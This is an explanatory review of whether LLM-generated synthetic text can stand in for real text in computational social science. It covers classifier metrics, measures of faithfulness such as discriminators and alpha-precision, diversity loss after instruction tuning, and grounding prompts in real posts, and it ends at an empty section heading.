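# Synthetic Text as a Substitute for Real Data in Computational Social Science

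## How computational social science measures things in text

Computational social science is the study of people and societies through large digital datasets. Much of that data is text, such as social media posts, news stories, party manifestos and parliamentary speeches. Researchers use it to find out, for instance, whether political parties have grown more populist or how often newspapers report police violence. No team can read millions of documents, so researchers usually label a small sample by hand, train software to label the rest, and count the labels.

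Instead of collecting text, researchers can ask a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude, to write it. Real text is text that people wrote in the setting under study, and synthetic text is text that a model wrote to replace or supplement it. Whether synthetic text can substitute for real text depends on what researchers use it for, which is easiest to see by following one measurement from start to finish.

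### From a construct to a number

Social scientists call the trait they want to measure in text a construct. Examples include sarcasm, populism, politeness and protest. Halterman and Keith (2025), in *What is a protest anyway?*, imagine a political scientist who suspects that large peaceful protests make people in a semi-autocratic country more willing to vote against the government. To test this, the researcher collects news articles and needs to identify which ones report a protest.

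To identify protests in text, researchers need a definition, which they write down in a codebook. Existing codebooks differ, and two can disagree without either being wrong. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, a widely used record of political violence, requires at least three participants and excludes labour strikes and events at which the protesters turn violent. The codebook of the Automatic Content Extraction programme includes both strikes and riots. A report of young people smashing shop windows therefore counts as a protest under the second definition but not the first.

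Annotators then apply the codebook to a sample of the articles. Often two or three people label each text to reveal disagreements, and researchers treat the agreed labels as the gold standard. They use these labels to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled texts how to label new ones. The classifier can be small. One common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and fits a logistic regression to those numbers. Researchers test the classifier on labelled texts held back from training and, if it does well enough, run it on the whole corpus. They then use the results to calculate a statistic, such as the share of articles that report a protest, how that share changes over time, or a regression coefficient linking protest coverage in a region to the opposition's vote there.

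Errors in the early steps of measurement carry through to the final statistic. Halterman and Keith simulated data in which peaceful protests slightly raised an outcome and violent events strongly lowered it, then had the events labelled using a codebook that did not mention violence. Over 250 runs, a more accurate language model narrowed the spread of the estimates, but they still centred on the wrong value. Correcting the model's labels against 1,000 human labels did not remove the bias either, because the simulated humans followed the same codebook. A prompt can also leave out violence. If a researcher asks a model only for news stories about protests, patterns in its training data will determine whether the protesters are violent.

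### Why real text is hard to get

Labelling text by hand is slow. Halterman and Keith describe a hypothetical researcher who relies on human labels alone and spends a year winning a grant, six months writing the codebook, and six more collecting the labels. The example is stylised, but its estimate for the codebook has a precedent. CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, took three to six people about six months.

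Labelling takes much longer when the construct is rare. Halterman (2023), in *Synthetically generated text for supervised text analysis*, calculates that if 0.5% of news stories describe police violence, annotators must read about 20,000 randomly chosen stories to expect 100 that do (100 ÷ 0.005). The journal version (Halterman 2025) uses a real corpus with a similarly rare category. Annotators had labelled all 21,391 sentences in a set of *Times of India* reports on the 2002 communal violence in Gujarat, and only 0.45% of them, about 96, describe police making arrests. Halterman estimates that labelling 500 such sentences with two or three annotators takes 3.3 to 5 hours of work. At that pace, 20,000 sentences would take 130 to 200 hours, and whole stories would take longer.

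One shortcut is to search by keyword, which raises the proportion of relevant documents but misses those that use different words. Another is active learning, in which a model picks the texts that annotators label next, so the sample comes to depend on the model.

Getting the text has also become harder. Twitter, now X, ended free academic access to its API (the interface through which software requests data) in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). X now sells posts at half a cent each and caps pay-as-you-go customers at three million a month. Twenty thousand posts for annotators to read would cost $100, which is trivial compared with the cost of the annotators' time. The several million posts often needed for the last step of the pipeline would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

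The European Union has begun to enforce researchers' access to platform data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, in part for obstructing researchers. According to the Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (July 2026), X has six months to give eligible researchers free access to public data and to drop contract terms that forbid them from scraping it (collecting it automatically from the site).

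Access does not guarantee a complete sample, however. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded more than 4,000 posts that Instagram and TikTok recommended to two automated accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German election campaigns, then looked for the same posts through the platforms' official research interfaces. In a later summary of the audit, *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report that Instagram's follower threshold alone excluded 49% of the posts. On TikTok, 18% to 23% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, as did roughly twice that share of political posts. These gaps are not random. A researcher studying hostility would tend to lose the posts that moderators removed for it, so "real text" is often a skewed sample of what people saw.

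Copyright and privacy add a last obstacle, because they can prevent researchers from sharing their texts after a study is finished. Most news articles are under copyright, platform terms restrict the sharing of posts, and personal narratives or free-form survey answers may be too sensitive to release even where the law permits it. As Halterman points out, other researchers then cannot reuse the labelled texts or replicate work that depended on them. Synthetic corpora are appealing partly because their creators can publish them.

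### How to tell whether a classifier is any good

Suppose annotators label 1,000 posts and find that 50 are sarcastic. A classifier labels the same posts, and the researcher cross-tabulates the two sets of labels in a confusion matrix.

| | Classifier: sarcastic | Classifier: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annotators: sarcastic** | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Annotators: not sarcastic** | 30 | 920 | 950 |
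| **Total** | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the proportion of labels that are correct, is (30 + 920) ÷ 1,000, or 95%. A program that labels every post "not sarcastic" would have the same accuracy without finding any sarcastic posts.

Precision is the share of posts labelled sarcastic that are sarcastic, here 30 ÷ 60, or 0.50. Recall is the share of sarcastic posts that the classifier labelled sarcastic, here 30 ÷ 50, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.55. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so a classifier cannot get a high F1 just by labelling every post sarcastic, even though its recall would be perfect.

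For the "not sarcastic" class, precision is 920 ÷ 940, recall is 920 ÷ 950 and F1 is 0.97. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two classes' F1 scores, (0.55 + 0.97) ÷ 2 = 0.76, so the 50 sarcastic posts count as much as the 950 others. The do-nothing program has the same accuracy as the classifier, but its F1 is 0 on the sarcastic class and 0.97 on the other, for a macro-F1 of 0.49.

A classifier with a respectable macro-F1 can still give a badly wrong estimate of how common a construct is. The classifier in the table finds 60% of sarcastic posts and wrongly flags about 3.2% of the others. On the test posts, the estimated share is 6% against a true 5%, which is tolerable. On a platform where only 0.5% of posts are sarcastic, the same error rates would produce 30 correct flags and about 314 false ones in every 10,000 posts. The researcher would report a share of 3.4%, nearly seven times the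 truth, because false positives far outnumber true positives when sarcasm is this rare.

Macro-F1 is also used to measure zero-shot classification, in which a language model labels texts from instructions alone, with no training data. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) tested 19 language models this way on 18 social science tasks, and the results depended heavily on the construct. On misinformation, the best model reached a macro-F1 of 0.84, slightly above the 0.82 that an earlier study obtained from a smaller model trained on human labels. For some other constructs, labelled examples still carry information that instructions leave out. On politeness, the best language model scored 0.68, compared with 0.76 for the trained model. On empathy in peer-support conversations, the best language model scored 0.31, below the 0.33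 expected from random guessing, while the trained model scored 0.72.

Cost is the other drawback. Ibrahim and Zaki estimate that labelling several million texts with the strongest models costs tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. In their tests, a new commercial model that can only choose from a list of labels cost a median of 44 times less, but its macro-F1 was a median of 0.12 lower than the best language model's. If such models improve, a small trained classifier will save less money.

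### How a language model writes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. To write, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. In Halterman's notation the probability of the next token is

p(wᵢ) = f(wᵢ₋₁, wᵢ₋₂, …, w₁, θ),

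where the w's are the preceding tokens and θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The notation is useful because it lays out what a researcher can change.

A prompt changes the tokens that precede the model's output. It may be an instruction ("write a political manifesto supporting free trade"), the opening of a document for the model to continue, such as a headline, or a set of examples to imitate. Prompts are easy to write and publish, but they work poorly when the model's training data contained little text of the desired kind.

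Temperature changes the probabilities from which the software draws each token. The model gives each candidate token a raw score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities with the formula exp(z/T) ÷ Σ exp(z/T), where T is the temperature and the sum runs over all candidates. At a temperature of 1, three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the top candidate has 87% and the last under 2%, so the text becomes predictable and repetitive. At 2, the split is 51%, 31% and 19%. Higher temperatures make the text more varied and eventually nonsensical. Related settings exclude unlikely candidates. Top-K keeps only the K most probable tokens, and top-P keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least P. Halterman notes that these settings generally alter style more than content.

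Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, θ. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) explain in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that developers first train a model on a very large general collection of text, then usually train it further on narrower material for tasks such as answering questions. A researcher can train it again on, for example, tweets about a war, so that its output resembles them. Unlike prompting, this requires a body of real text to train on and specialised computer chips.

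Whatever settings a researcher chooses, the model draws text from its own distribution, which depends on those settings, the prompt and the training data. Posts by people on a given platform follow a different distribution. Generating 100,000 posts instead of 1,000 gives a more precise estimate of the model's distribution but does not bring it closer to that of the human posts. The faithfulness of synthetic text is how closely the two distributions match.

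### Three jobs for synthetic text

Researchers have proposed using synthetic text for three different purposes, and a collection of posts that suits one may be useless for another.

Researchers can use synthetic text to train a classifier. To detect sarcasm, for example, they generate sarcastic and ordinary posts, train the classifier on them, discard the synthetic posts and run the classifier on real ones. The proportions need not be realistic, because the classifier is learning what separates the two classes. Half the synthetic posts can be sarcastic even if only one in twenty is on the platform. But they should cover the different ways people are sarcastic, since the classifier will tend to miss any that are absent. Researchers can catch this failure by testing the classifier on a modest set of real labelled posts.

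A more ambitious use treats synthetic texts as observations of people and measures shares or correlations directly from them. This requires the proportions in the synthetic texts to match those in real writing. If half the generated posts are sarcastic because the prompt asked for half, that share only reflects the prompt. The texts would also have to vary with age, party or country as real people's writing does, and a researcher who uses synthetic text because real text is unavailable has little to check this against. Halterman rules this use out, writing that synthetic text "should never be used to draw substantive conclusions". Others have proposed using language models in place of survey respondents.

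The remaining use of synthetic text is to make an estimate from real data more precise. Suppose a researcher hand-labels 500 randomly chosen posts and finds that 5% are sarcastic. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.1% to 6.9%, which is too wide to detect most trends. A large, cheap, machine-made supplement can narrow it, as long as the researcher uses the 500 real posts to measure the error in the machine-made figures and subtracts it. Halterman and Keith recommend this kind of procedure for labels that a language model has put on real texts, and the same reasoning can apply to texts that a model wrote. The synthetic text can be less accurate here than in the other uses because the real sample corrects the average error. A poor supplement leaves the interval wide but doesn't bias the estimate.

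## What it means for synthetic text to be faithful

Real posts follow a distribution p, and the language model draws from a distribution q. Both are distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is a text and y is its label, such as "sarcastic". Synthetic text is faithful to the extent that q is close to p.

Social media posts do not share a single distribution p. *Towards High-Fidelity Synthetic Multi-platform Social Media Datasets via Large Language Models* (Tari, Šereiva and colleagues, 2025) reports that real Instagram posts by Dutch influencers averaged 2.65 hashtags each, while real Reddit posts about the 2022 US midterm elections averaged 0.06. Synthetic posts that match the Instagram collection will be poor copies of the Reddit one, so a researcher has to name the platform, period and population before asking whether the text is faithful.

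### The parts that can fail

The joint distribution of texts x and labels y factors as p(x, y) = p(y) × p(x | y), where p(y) is the share of each class and p(x | y) is the distribution of texts within a class. A researcher who generates data usually sets p(y) by asking for, say, 500 sarcastic and 500 ordinary posts, and the model supplies the texts. Each text then carries the label the researcher asked for, whether or not it fits.

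Wrong class shares are the easiest fault to fix. If 5% of real posts are sarcastic and 50% of the synthetic ones are, the researcher can discard sarcastic synthetic posts until the shares match. This requires knowing the real share, which is often what the study is meant to estimate.

The texts within a class are harder to get right. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, had three team members read hundreds of real and generated sarcastic posts and note the differences. Given a simple prompt, with no real text and no list of the forms sarcasm takes, ChatGPT kept to a few topics and a few superficial kinds of sarcasm, often opening with "Oh" or "Wow". The style of the posts also made them recognizable as synthetic.

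Labels can be wrong even when the texts are good. Halterman trained a classifier to find populist sentences in party manifestos, assuming that prompts for populist text produce it and other prompts do not. A model asked for sarcasm, though, may instead write an angry but sincere complaint, which would then be mislabeled as sarcasm in the training data. Tests of the texts alone cannot detect such errors. If every label in a balanced set of real posts were swapped, the texts and class shares would stay the same, but a classifier trained on the set would get nearly everything backwards. Researchers can check the labels by having annotators apply the codebook to a sample without seeing the requested labels.

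### Distance and the discriminator

Total variation distance, or TV, puts a number on how far apart two distributions are:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no text in common. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that p and q give to any set of texts. If 40% of real posts and 70% of synthetic posts contain an emoji, TV is at least 0.30. The same formula works for pairs of texts and labels. With 5% sarcasm in one dataset and 50% in the other, TV is 0.45 even if the posts within each class are flawless.

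Nobody can compute the sum directly, because nobody knows the probability of every possible post. But a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell real text from synthetic text, can be used to test whether the two distributions differ. In the procedure that *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes, researchers mix equal numbers of real and synthetic texts, shuffle them, train the discriminator on one part and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are the same, accuracy should stay near 50%.

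Accuracy converts into distance as follows. Since half of the texts are real, the chance of drawing text x from the real half is ½p(x), and the chance of drawing it from the synthetic half is ½q(x). The best possible discriminator picks whichever is larger, so its accuracy is ½ Σ max(p(x), q(x)). The larger of two numbers a and b is ½(a + b) + ½|a − b|. Because p and q each sum to 1, the maxima add up to 1 + TV, and therefore

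best possible accuracy = (1 + TV) ÷ 2.

An actual discriminator can be no more accurate than the best possible one, so if the actual one has expected accuracy A, TV is at least 2A − 1. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) also proves this inequality. An accuracy of 85% thus implies a TV of at least about 0.70. This bound is approximate because of sampling error. With 1,000 held-out texts, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy runs from roughly 83% to 87%, and the bound from 0.66 to 0.74.

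Discriminator accuracy gives only a lower bound on TV. An accuracy of 55% shows that TV is at least 0.10, but the true distance could be far greater if the discriminator is weak or was trained on little data. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, conclude that a limited discriminator may detect a poor generator but cannot establish that a generator is good.

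TV also does not measure whether a difference matters. If a model ended every post with a full stop and no real user did, TV would be 1 and a discriminator would be right every time, though the full stop might be irrelevant to the study. Discriminator accuracy is therefore more useful for comparing generators than for deciding whether one is good enough. Halterman trained a model on real tweets about the war in Ukraine, generated synthetic ones under 56 combinations of settings, and kept the combination whose output a discriminator identified least accurately. The discriminator's accuracy ranged from 0.67 to 0.99, so TV was at least 0.34 even with the best settings.

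The answer also depends on how much text the discriminator sees at once. If 40% of real posts and 60% of synthetic posts contain an emoji and they differ in no other way, the best discriminator is right 60% of the time when judging one post at a time. If it sees 25 posts from the same source and guesses "synthetic" when at least 13 have an emoji, it is right 85% of the time. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) proves a similar general result, with error terms that shrink exponentially as more texts are joined. In *InstaSynth*, Bertaglia, Heisig and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in Instagram posts generated by ChatGPT, which could look realistic individually but as a collection lacked diversity, connections between topics and realistic patterns of interaction between users.

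Veselovsky and colleagues report a related figure, believability, which is the share of a synthetic dataset that a discriminator labels as real. It has to be compared with the share of genuine posts that the discriminator labels as real, which was 95% in their study, because a discriminator that labels everything real would give any dataset 100%. If r is the share for genuine posts and b is believability, the discriminator's accuracy on balanced data is (r + 1 − b) ÷ 2, and TV is at least r − b. With r at 95%, a believability of 25% gives the 85% accuracy and the 0.70 bound from before. Believability is meaningless if the researcher has already used the same discriminator to discard unconvincing texts.

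### Tests that see part of the text

Several common checks are, in effect, discriminators that look at only one aspect of a text. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this restriction can make two distributions seem closer than they are, but never farther apart, and that adding information can only tighten the estimate.

The simplest way to compare real and synthetic text is to count features such as word categories in each and compare the rates. *When Detection Fails* (2025) uses a standard inventory of grammatical features and adds some that suit social media: mentions, links, emojis, the ratio of capital to small letters, offensive language and misspellings. Researchers can see from such counts what to fix, which a discriminator's single score doesn't show. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) used feature counts to find consistent differences between human and generated replies, though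 each generated reply was plausible on its own. But two corpora can match on every count and still say different things, and averages can hide a lack of variety. If every synthetic post has two hashtags, while half of real posts have none and half have four, both sets average two.

Comparing embeddings instead tests whether synthetic text covers the same range of meanings as real text. Halterman converts each document to an embedding, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions, and plots real and synthetic documents on the same chart. His synthetic news stories about the 2002 violence in Gujarat left gaps where real stories discussed party politics and a disputed temple site, so he wrote new prompts to fill them. However, a two-dimensional chart discards most of the information in an embedding, and embeddings tend to reflect subject more than tone, so sincere and sarcastic complaints about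 a late train may appear in nearly the same place.

Human readers notice awkward or implausible writing, but they judge one text at a time and do not know what the model never writes. Suppose a model can produce only one sentence, a good one. A reader who knows only what real sentences look like would find its output as hard to tell from human text as a perfect model's. Hashimoto and colleagues, who give this example, propose combining ratings of how typical a sentence is, averaged over 20 crowdworkers, with the probability the model gave the sentence. The resulting score runs from 0 (completely distinguishable from human text) to 1 (indistinguishable). On a task of writing headlines for news stories, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 raised the score based on human ratings alone from 0.58 to 0.92, but lowered the combined score from 0.53 to 0.26 because the headlines became less diverse.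 Good human ratings are therefore weak evidence of faithfulness, and synthetic text can get them even on difficult constructs. In *A Multi-Aspect Evaluation Framework for Synthetic Data* (Majer, Barić and colleagues, 2026), annotators did not easily tell synthetic ironic and sarcastic tweets from the originals.

### Fidelity, diversity and authenticity

A researcher cannot tell from a single distance between real and synthetic text whether the model writes things that people would not, or leaves out things that people do write. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021) measures these faults separately and adds a measure of copying. It uses "fidelity" more narrowly than "faithfulness", to mean how closely individual synthetic items resemble real ones.

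All three measures work on embeddings. The α-support of the real data is the smallest region that contains a share α of the real items, so the 0.5-support holds the most typical half. Then

- α-precision, the measure of fidelity, is the share of synthetic items that fall within the α-support of the real data;
- β-recall, the measure of diversity, is the share of real items that fall within the β-support of the synthetic data;
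- authenticity is the share of synthetic items that are not near-copies of a real one.

Older versions of precision and recall correspond to α = β = 1 and test only whether an item falls anywhere in the other distribution's range. Varying α and β also checks proportions. If the distributions match, half of the synthetic posts should lie in the region that holds the most typical half of the real posts. If 90% do, the synthetic posts are too typical. Alaa and colleagues prove that α-precision equals α and β-recall equals β at every level only if the two distributions are equal. They summarize each curve as one minus twice its average gap from this ideal, so a perfect match scores 1.

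The gain showed in a test on handwritten digits, in which the team replaced more and more of the synthetic digits 1 to 9 with zeros. The older precision and recall did not change until the other digits were gone, whereas the summary of β-recall fell steadily and that of α-precision stayed the same, as it should. In a second test, four generators imitated the records of Brazilian COVID patients. For each measure, the researchers took the generator it ranked first, trained a model on that generator's output to predict deaths, and scored the predictions on real patients by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.55 with the generator ranked first by the older precision and 0.79 with the one ranked first by α-precision.

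To test for copying, Alaa and colleagues find the real item closest to each synthetic one. They count the synthetic item as a copy if it is closer to that real item than any other real item is. Authenticity is the share of items not counted as copies. By this rule, even a new post written by a human counts as a copy whenever it and its closest real post are each other's nearest neighbours, which happens at least half the time for independent draws from a smooth distribution. Alaa and colleagues read an authenticity of 0.4 on patient records as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed, but new records might score about the same. The fair benchmark is the score of real texts held back from the comparison set.

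Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, later ran simple checks on these and similar measures, using artificial data for which they knew the right answers. Every measure failed many of the checks. The summary of β-recall failed both checks in which nine of ten clusters disappeared from the synthetic data, much like a model leaving out most kinds of sarcasm. Coverage, proposed by Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020) in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, passed both. It is the share of real items with a synthetic item close by. No measure could detect a large difference in one dimension among many identical ones, a serious weakness for text, whose embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. In 64 dimensions, the best attainable summary of α-precision was around 0.5, a score that meant bad data in fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that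 none of the measures can show whether a generator is good in absolute terms. The measures can still help to rank generators on the same real data with the same embedding.

### Train on synthetic, test on real

All the tests so far compare texts directly with other texts. "Train on synthetic, test on real" instead evaluates synthetic data through a classification task. The researcher trains a classifier on the synthetic data, runs it on real posts that annotators have labelled, and reports a score such as macro-F1. Veselovsky and colleagues state the underlying assumption that if the construct is properly present in the synthetic data, a classifier trained on them will generalise to human data. The score needs to be compared with a ceiling, which is the score of the same classifier trained on real labelled posts.

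This is the only one of the tests that examines labels, since bad labels produce a bad classifier. It also comes closest to what most social scientists want to know, but it is only indirect evidence of faithfulness. A low score may mean that the classifier is too small for the construct or that the real test labels are noisy. A high score means only that the classifier learned roughly the right boundary between the classes from the synthetic posts, not that the posts have the right class shares. The score also applies to only one type of classifier, and nobody can try them all, as Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues (2022) point out in *Synthetic Data*. They describe a variant for researchers who plan to use synthetic data only to choose a method, in which the researchers train several classifiers on each dataset and check whether both datasets rank them in the same order.

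### Three hard cases

Disagreements between the tests are most useful on obviously odd datasets, such as one real post copied a thousand times, an exact copy of the real dataset, or a set of caricatures that train a good classifier but resemble nothing anyone wrote.

| Test | One post, 1,000 copies | Exact copy of the dataset | Caricatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on synthetic, test on real | Fails | Passes | Passes |
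| Discriminator trained on these data | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Believability, using an existing discriminator | Usually passes | Passes | Fails |
| α-precision | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| β-recall and embedding coverage | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Authenticity | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Word categories | Usually fails | Passes | Usually fails |
| Human judgement, one post at a time | Passes | Passes | Fails |

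A synthetic dataset could consist of one real post copied a thousand times. Readers would accept every copy as real, and so would a discriminator trained earlier on other data, unless the post was among the 5% of genuine ones it rejects. A discriminator trained on this dataset would quickly learn to recognise the post. The older precision measure would give a perfect score of 1, but the summary of α-precision could not exceed 0.5, because the copies all sit at a single level of typicality instead of spreading over every level. Milder repetition is common, and measures do detect it. *SynAE* (2026), which evaluates synthetic test data for AI agents that use software tools, found that raising the rate of duplicates lowered both fidelity and diversity scores. Blanking out more of each item and having a model refill it lowered fidelity but raised diversity, so the two scores do not always change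 in the same direction.

An exact copy of the real dataset would score perfectly on every measure of resemblance and fail only on authenticity. A near-copy won the 2020 Hide-and-Seek challenge, which asked for synthetic records of intensive-care patients and ranked 16 entries by the accuracy of models trained on them. The winning entry was the real records with random noise added, and Alaa and colleagues later found it among the least authentic.

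A copy of a dataset is as faithful as the original but adds no new evidence. If a researcher copies 500 labelled posts and treats the result as 1,000, a 95% confidence interval of 3.1% to 6.9% narrows to 3.6% to 6.4% without any new information. A generator that keeps drawing from 1,000 stored posts is not faithful, because it cannot produce any other post. Where nearly every post is unique, its total variation distance (TV) from the real distribution p is close to 1.

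Synthetic text can be unlike anything people write and still train a good classifier. Suppose that one number measures how sarcastic a post sounds, and that it averages 0 for ordinary posts and 2 for sarcastic ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. If the classes are equally common, the best rule is to call a post sarcastic above 1, which is right 84% of the time. Now suppose a model exaggerates the difference, so that its ordinary posts average −4 and its sarcastic ones 6, with the same standard deviation. The midpoint is still 1, so a classifier trained on the synthetic posts learns the same rule and is also right 84% of the time on real posts, even though a discriminator can tell real posts from synthetic ones with 98% accuracy. The rule stays the same because the model shifted both classes by the same amount in opposite directions. If it exaggerated only the sarcastic posts,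 and ordinary ones still averaged 0, the threshold would move to 3 and the classifier would miss 84% of real sarcastic posts.

Bertaglia and colleagues generated Instagram posts to train a detector of undisclosed advertisements and found that making the posts resemble real ones could conflict with training a good classifier.

### Truth, privacy and usefulness

A faithful corpus need not be accurate about the world. People post rumours and mistakes, so a model that corrected them would produce a less faithful corpus. A synthetic post can also match the style and subject of real posts from a war zone while describing an attack that never happened. Halterman calls the factual content of synthetic text "imaginary", and none of the tests above would detect that the attack was invented.

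Faithfulness does not bring privacy either. Jordon and colleagues give a rule of thumb that privacy falls as resemblance to the original data rises. They also warn that comparing a synthetic dataset with the real one can never rigorously establish that it is private. The strongest guarantees, such as differential privacy (a limit on how much any one person's data can change the output), apply to the procedure that generated the data. A high authenticity score therefore does not ensure privacy. A generator that avoided every real record would leave holes in the synthetic data that show where the records were. Unusual people are the hardest to protect. Jordon and colleagues give the example of a multi-billionaire in wealth data, whom a generator must either misrepresent or risk exposing. The equivalent in text might be the only person in a small town who posts about a rare illness.

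Usefulness is also distinct from faithfulness. A researcher may depart from p on purpose, by balancing the classes in a training set or removing a historical bias. Other departures may make the text unsuitable for one analysis but not another. D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had four language models answer a European survey on attitudes to AI in place of real respondents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted individuals' answers with the lowest error, but other models sometimes came closer to the spread of answers across the population. Some samples put age and education groups in the right order but got the levels wrong. A researcher could have used those samples to compare groups but not to estimate the average attitude.

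## Grounding in real examples

Grounding means putting real text in the prompt and asking the model to write similar texts or rewrite the original. It addresses the lack of variety in text produced by simple prompting. When Veselovsky and colleagues used simple prompts to generate sarcastic posts, the posts covered few topics in one polished style, even though the settings favoured variety. They used a temperature of 1, did not exclude unlikely tokens, and penalised words that had already appeared. The narrowness seems to come mostly from how developers train models to follow instructions.

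### Why tuned models repeat themselves

A base model, which has not been tuned, can continue almost any kind of document. Developers usually tune it first on sample answers to instructions and then on judgements of which of two answers is better. The tuned model is more useful, but its output is often much less varied.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace much of the loss to the judgements, because people tend to prefer familiar text. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which raters had scored both answers as equally correct, and found that raters still tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. Typical here means more probable according to a base model. The team writes the raters' score as

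r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + noise,

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r_true its real merit, π_ref the base model's probability, and α the weight that raters put on typicality. Their estimates of α were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. Preference training rewards high scores and imposes a penalty, of strength β, for departing from the base model. The best solution to that problem is

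π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β.

If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so training raises the base model's probabilities to the power γ. Suppose three equally good posts have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With γ = 3, these become 89%, 11% and 0.4% after normalization. This is like lowering the temperature, but for whole texts instead of single tokens.

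The sample answers used in training also affect diversity. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. One version learned from sample answers written by two other models and lost 62% of its diversity of meaning before any preference training. On a story-writing task, 16 stories from the base model amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, and 16 from the finished models to about 2.6, though a judge model preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Vocabulary became more varied as meanings converged, so a researcher who checked only word counts would have missed the change.

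Some habits of language models have identifiable sources. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's tuning data. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that the chat template, the fixed layout that software wraps around a user's message, itself reduces the variety of topics.

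Synthetic text is often, but not always, less varied than human text. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared how often two answers to the same prompt match for models and for people. On three social surveys, three of four tuned models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people. On programming problems, where they measured similarity instead of exact repetition, the ratio ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratio close to 1 on the surveys for all four models. This remedy suits researchers who have plenty of real text.

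Zhang and colleagues increase diversity without using real text. Their prompt asks for several answers at once, each with its probability, and it made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. When asked to name a US state, models kept returning a few, such as California and Texas, but the probabilities that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote out for all 50 were close to the states' frequencies in a large web corpus. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also attributes this gap between sampled and stated distributions to instruction tuning. But the prompt at best recovers the distribution of the base model's training data. A researcher who studies Dutch influencers needs the distribution of their posts, and the posts themselves are the surest source for it.

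### How to ground a prompt

The simplest method starts from one real text. Veselovsky and colleagues put a tweet in the prompt and ask ChatGPT for new sarcastic texts with a similar meaning, then for non-sarcastic ones. They delete preambles such as "Sure, here you go:" from the output. They recommend generating several texts from each tweet, because the later ones covered more topics and more interesting kinds of sarcasm than the first.

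Rewriting a real text keeps more of the original than generating similar texts does. From "Train late again, missed my meeting", a model might write "Thrilled to spend another morning on platform 4" as the sarcastic version and "My train was late, so I missed a meeting" as the sincere one. Because the two share a topic, a classifier cannot use the topic to tell the classes apart. Rewriting also helps when a construct is rare, since a researcher can start from ordinary posts without finding any sarcastic ones. Neither method requires labels, and Veselovsky and colleagues discarded the labels of the tweets they used for grounding. They propose generating similar texts to broaden topics and rewriting to match style.

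Other researchers show the model several examples at once. In *The Synthetic Imputation Approach*, Timoneda (2025) draws five real texts at random for each synthetic one and asks for a text of similar length with different names, countries and topics. In his illustration, GPT-4o was given five sentences from European party manifestos and wrote about Canadian school reform in the 1960s. The subject is new, but the text is 43 words long, about twice the average length of the real sentences, and reads like a brochure. Tari and colleagues instead cluster posts from several platforms by topic, pick a topic at random, show the model posts from that cluster and ask for five more. The survey *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model shown examples may return near-duplicates or copy their phrasing.

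A researcher can also retrieve passages from another corpus. *SynthesizRR* (Divekar and Durrett, 2024) gives the model a different retrieved passage for each text and has it turn the passage into an example of the desired class. On six datasets, including ones on tone and humour, the resulting texts were more diverse, closer to human writing and better for training classifiers than those generated from a prompt with 32 fixed examples. *CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) uses a few hand-written examples to search large web corpora for similar documents, which a model then converts into question-answering or summarization data. Retrieval adds variety easily, but the topics come from the corpus searched, which may be nothing like the platform under study.

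### A mixture centred on real texts

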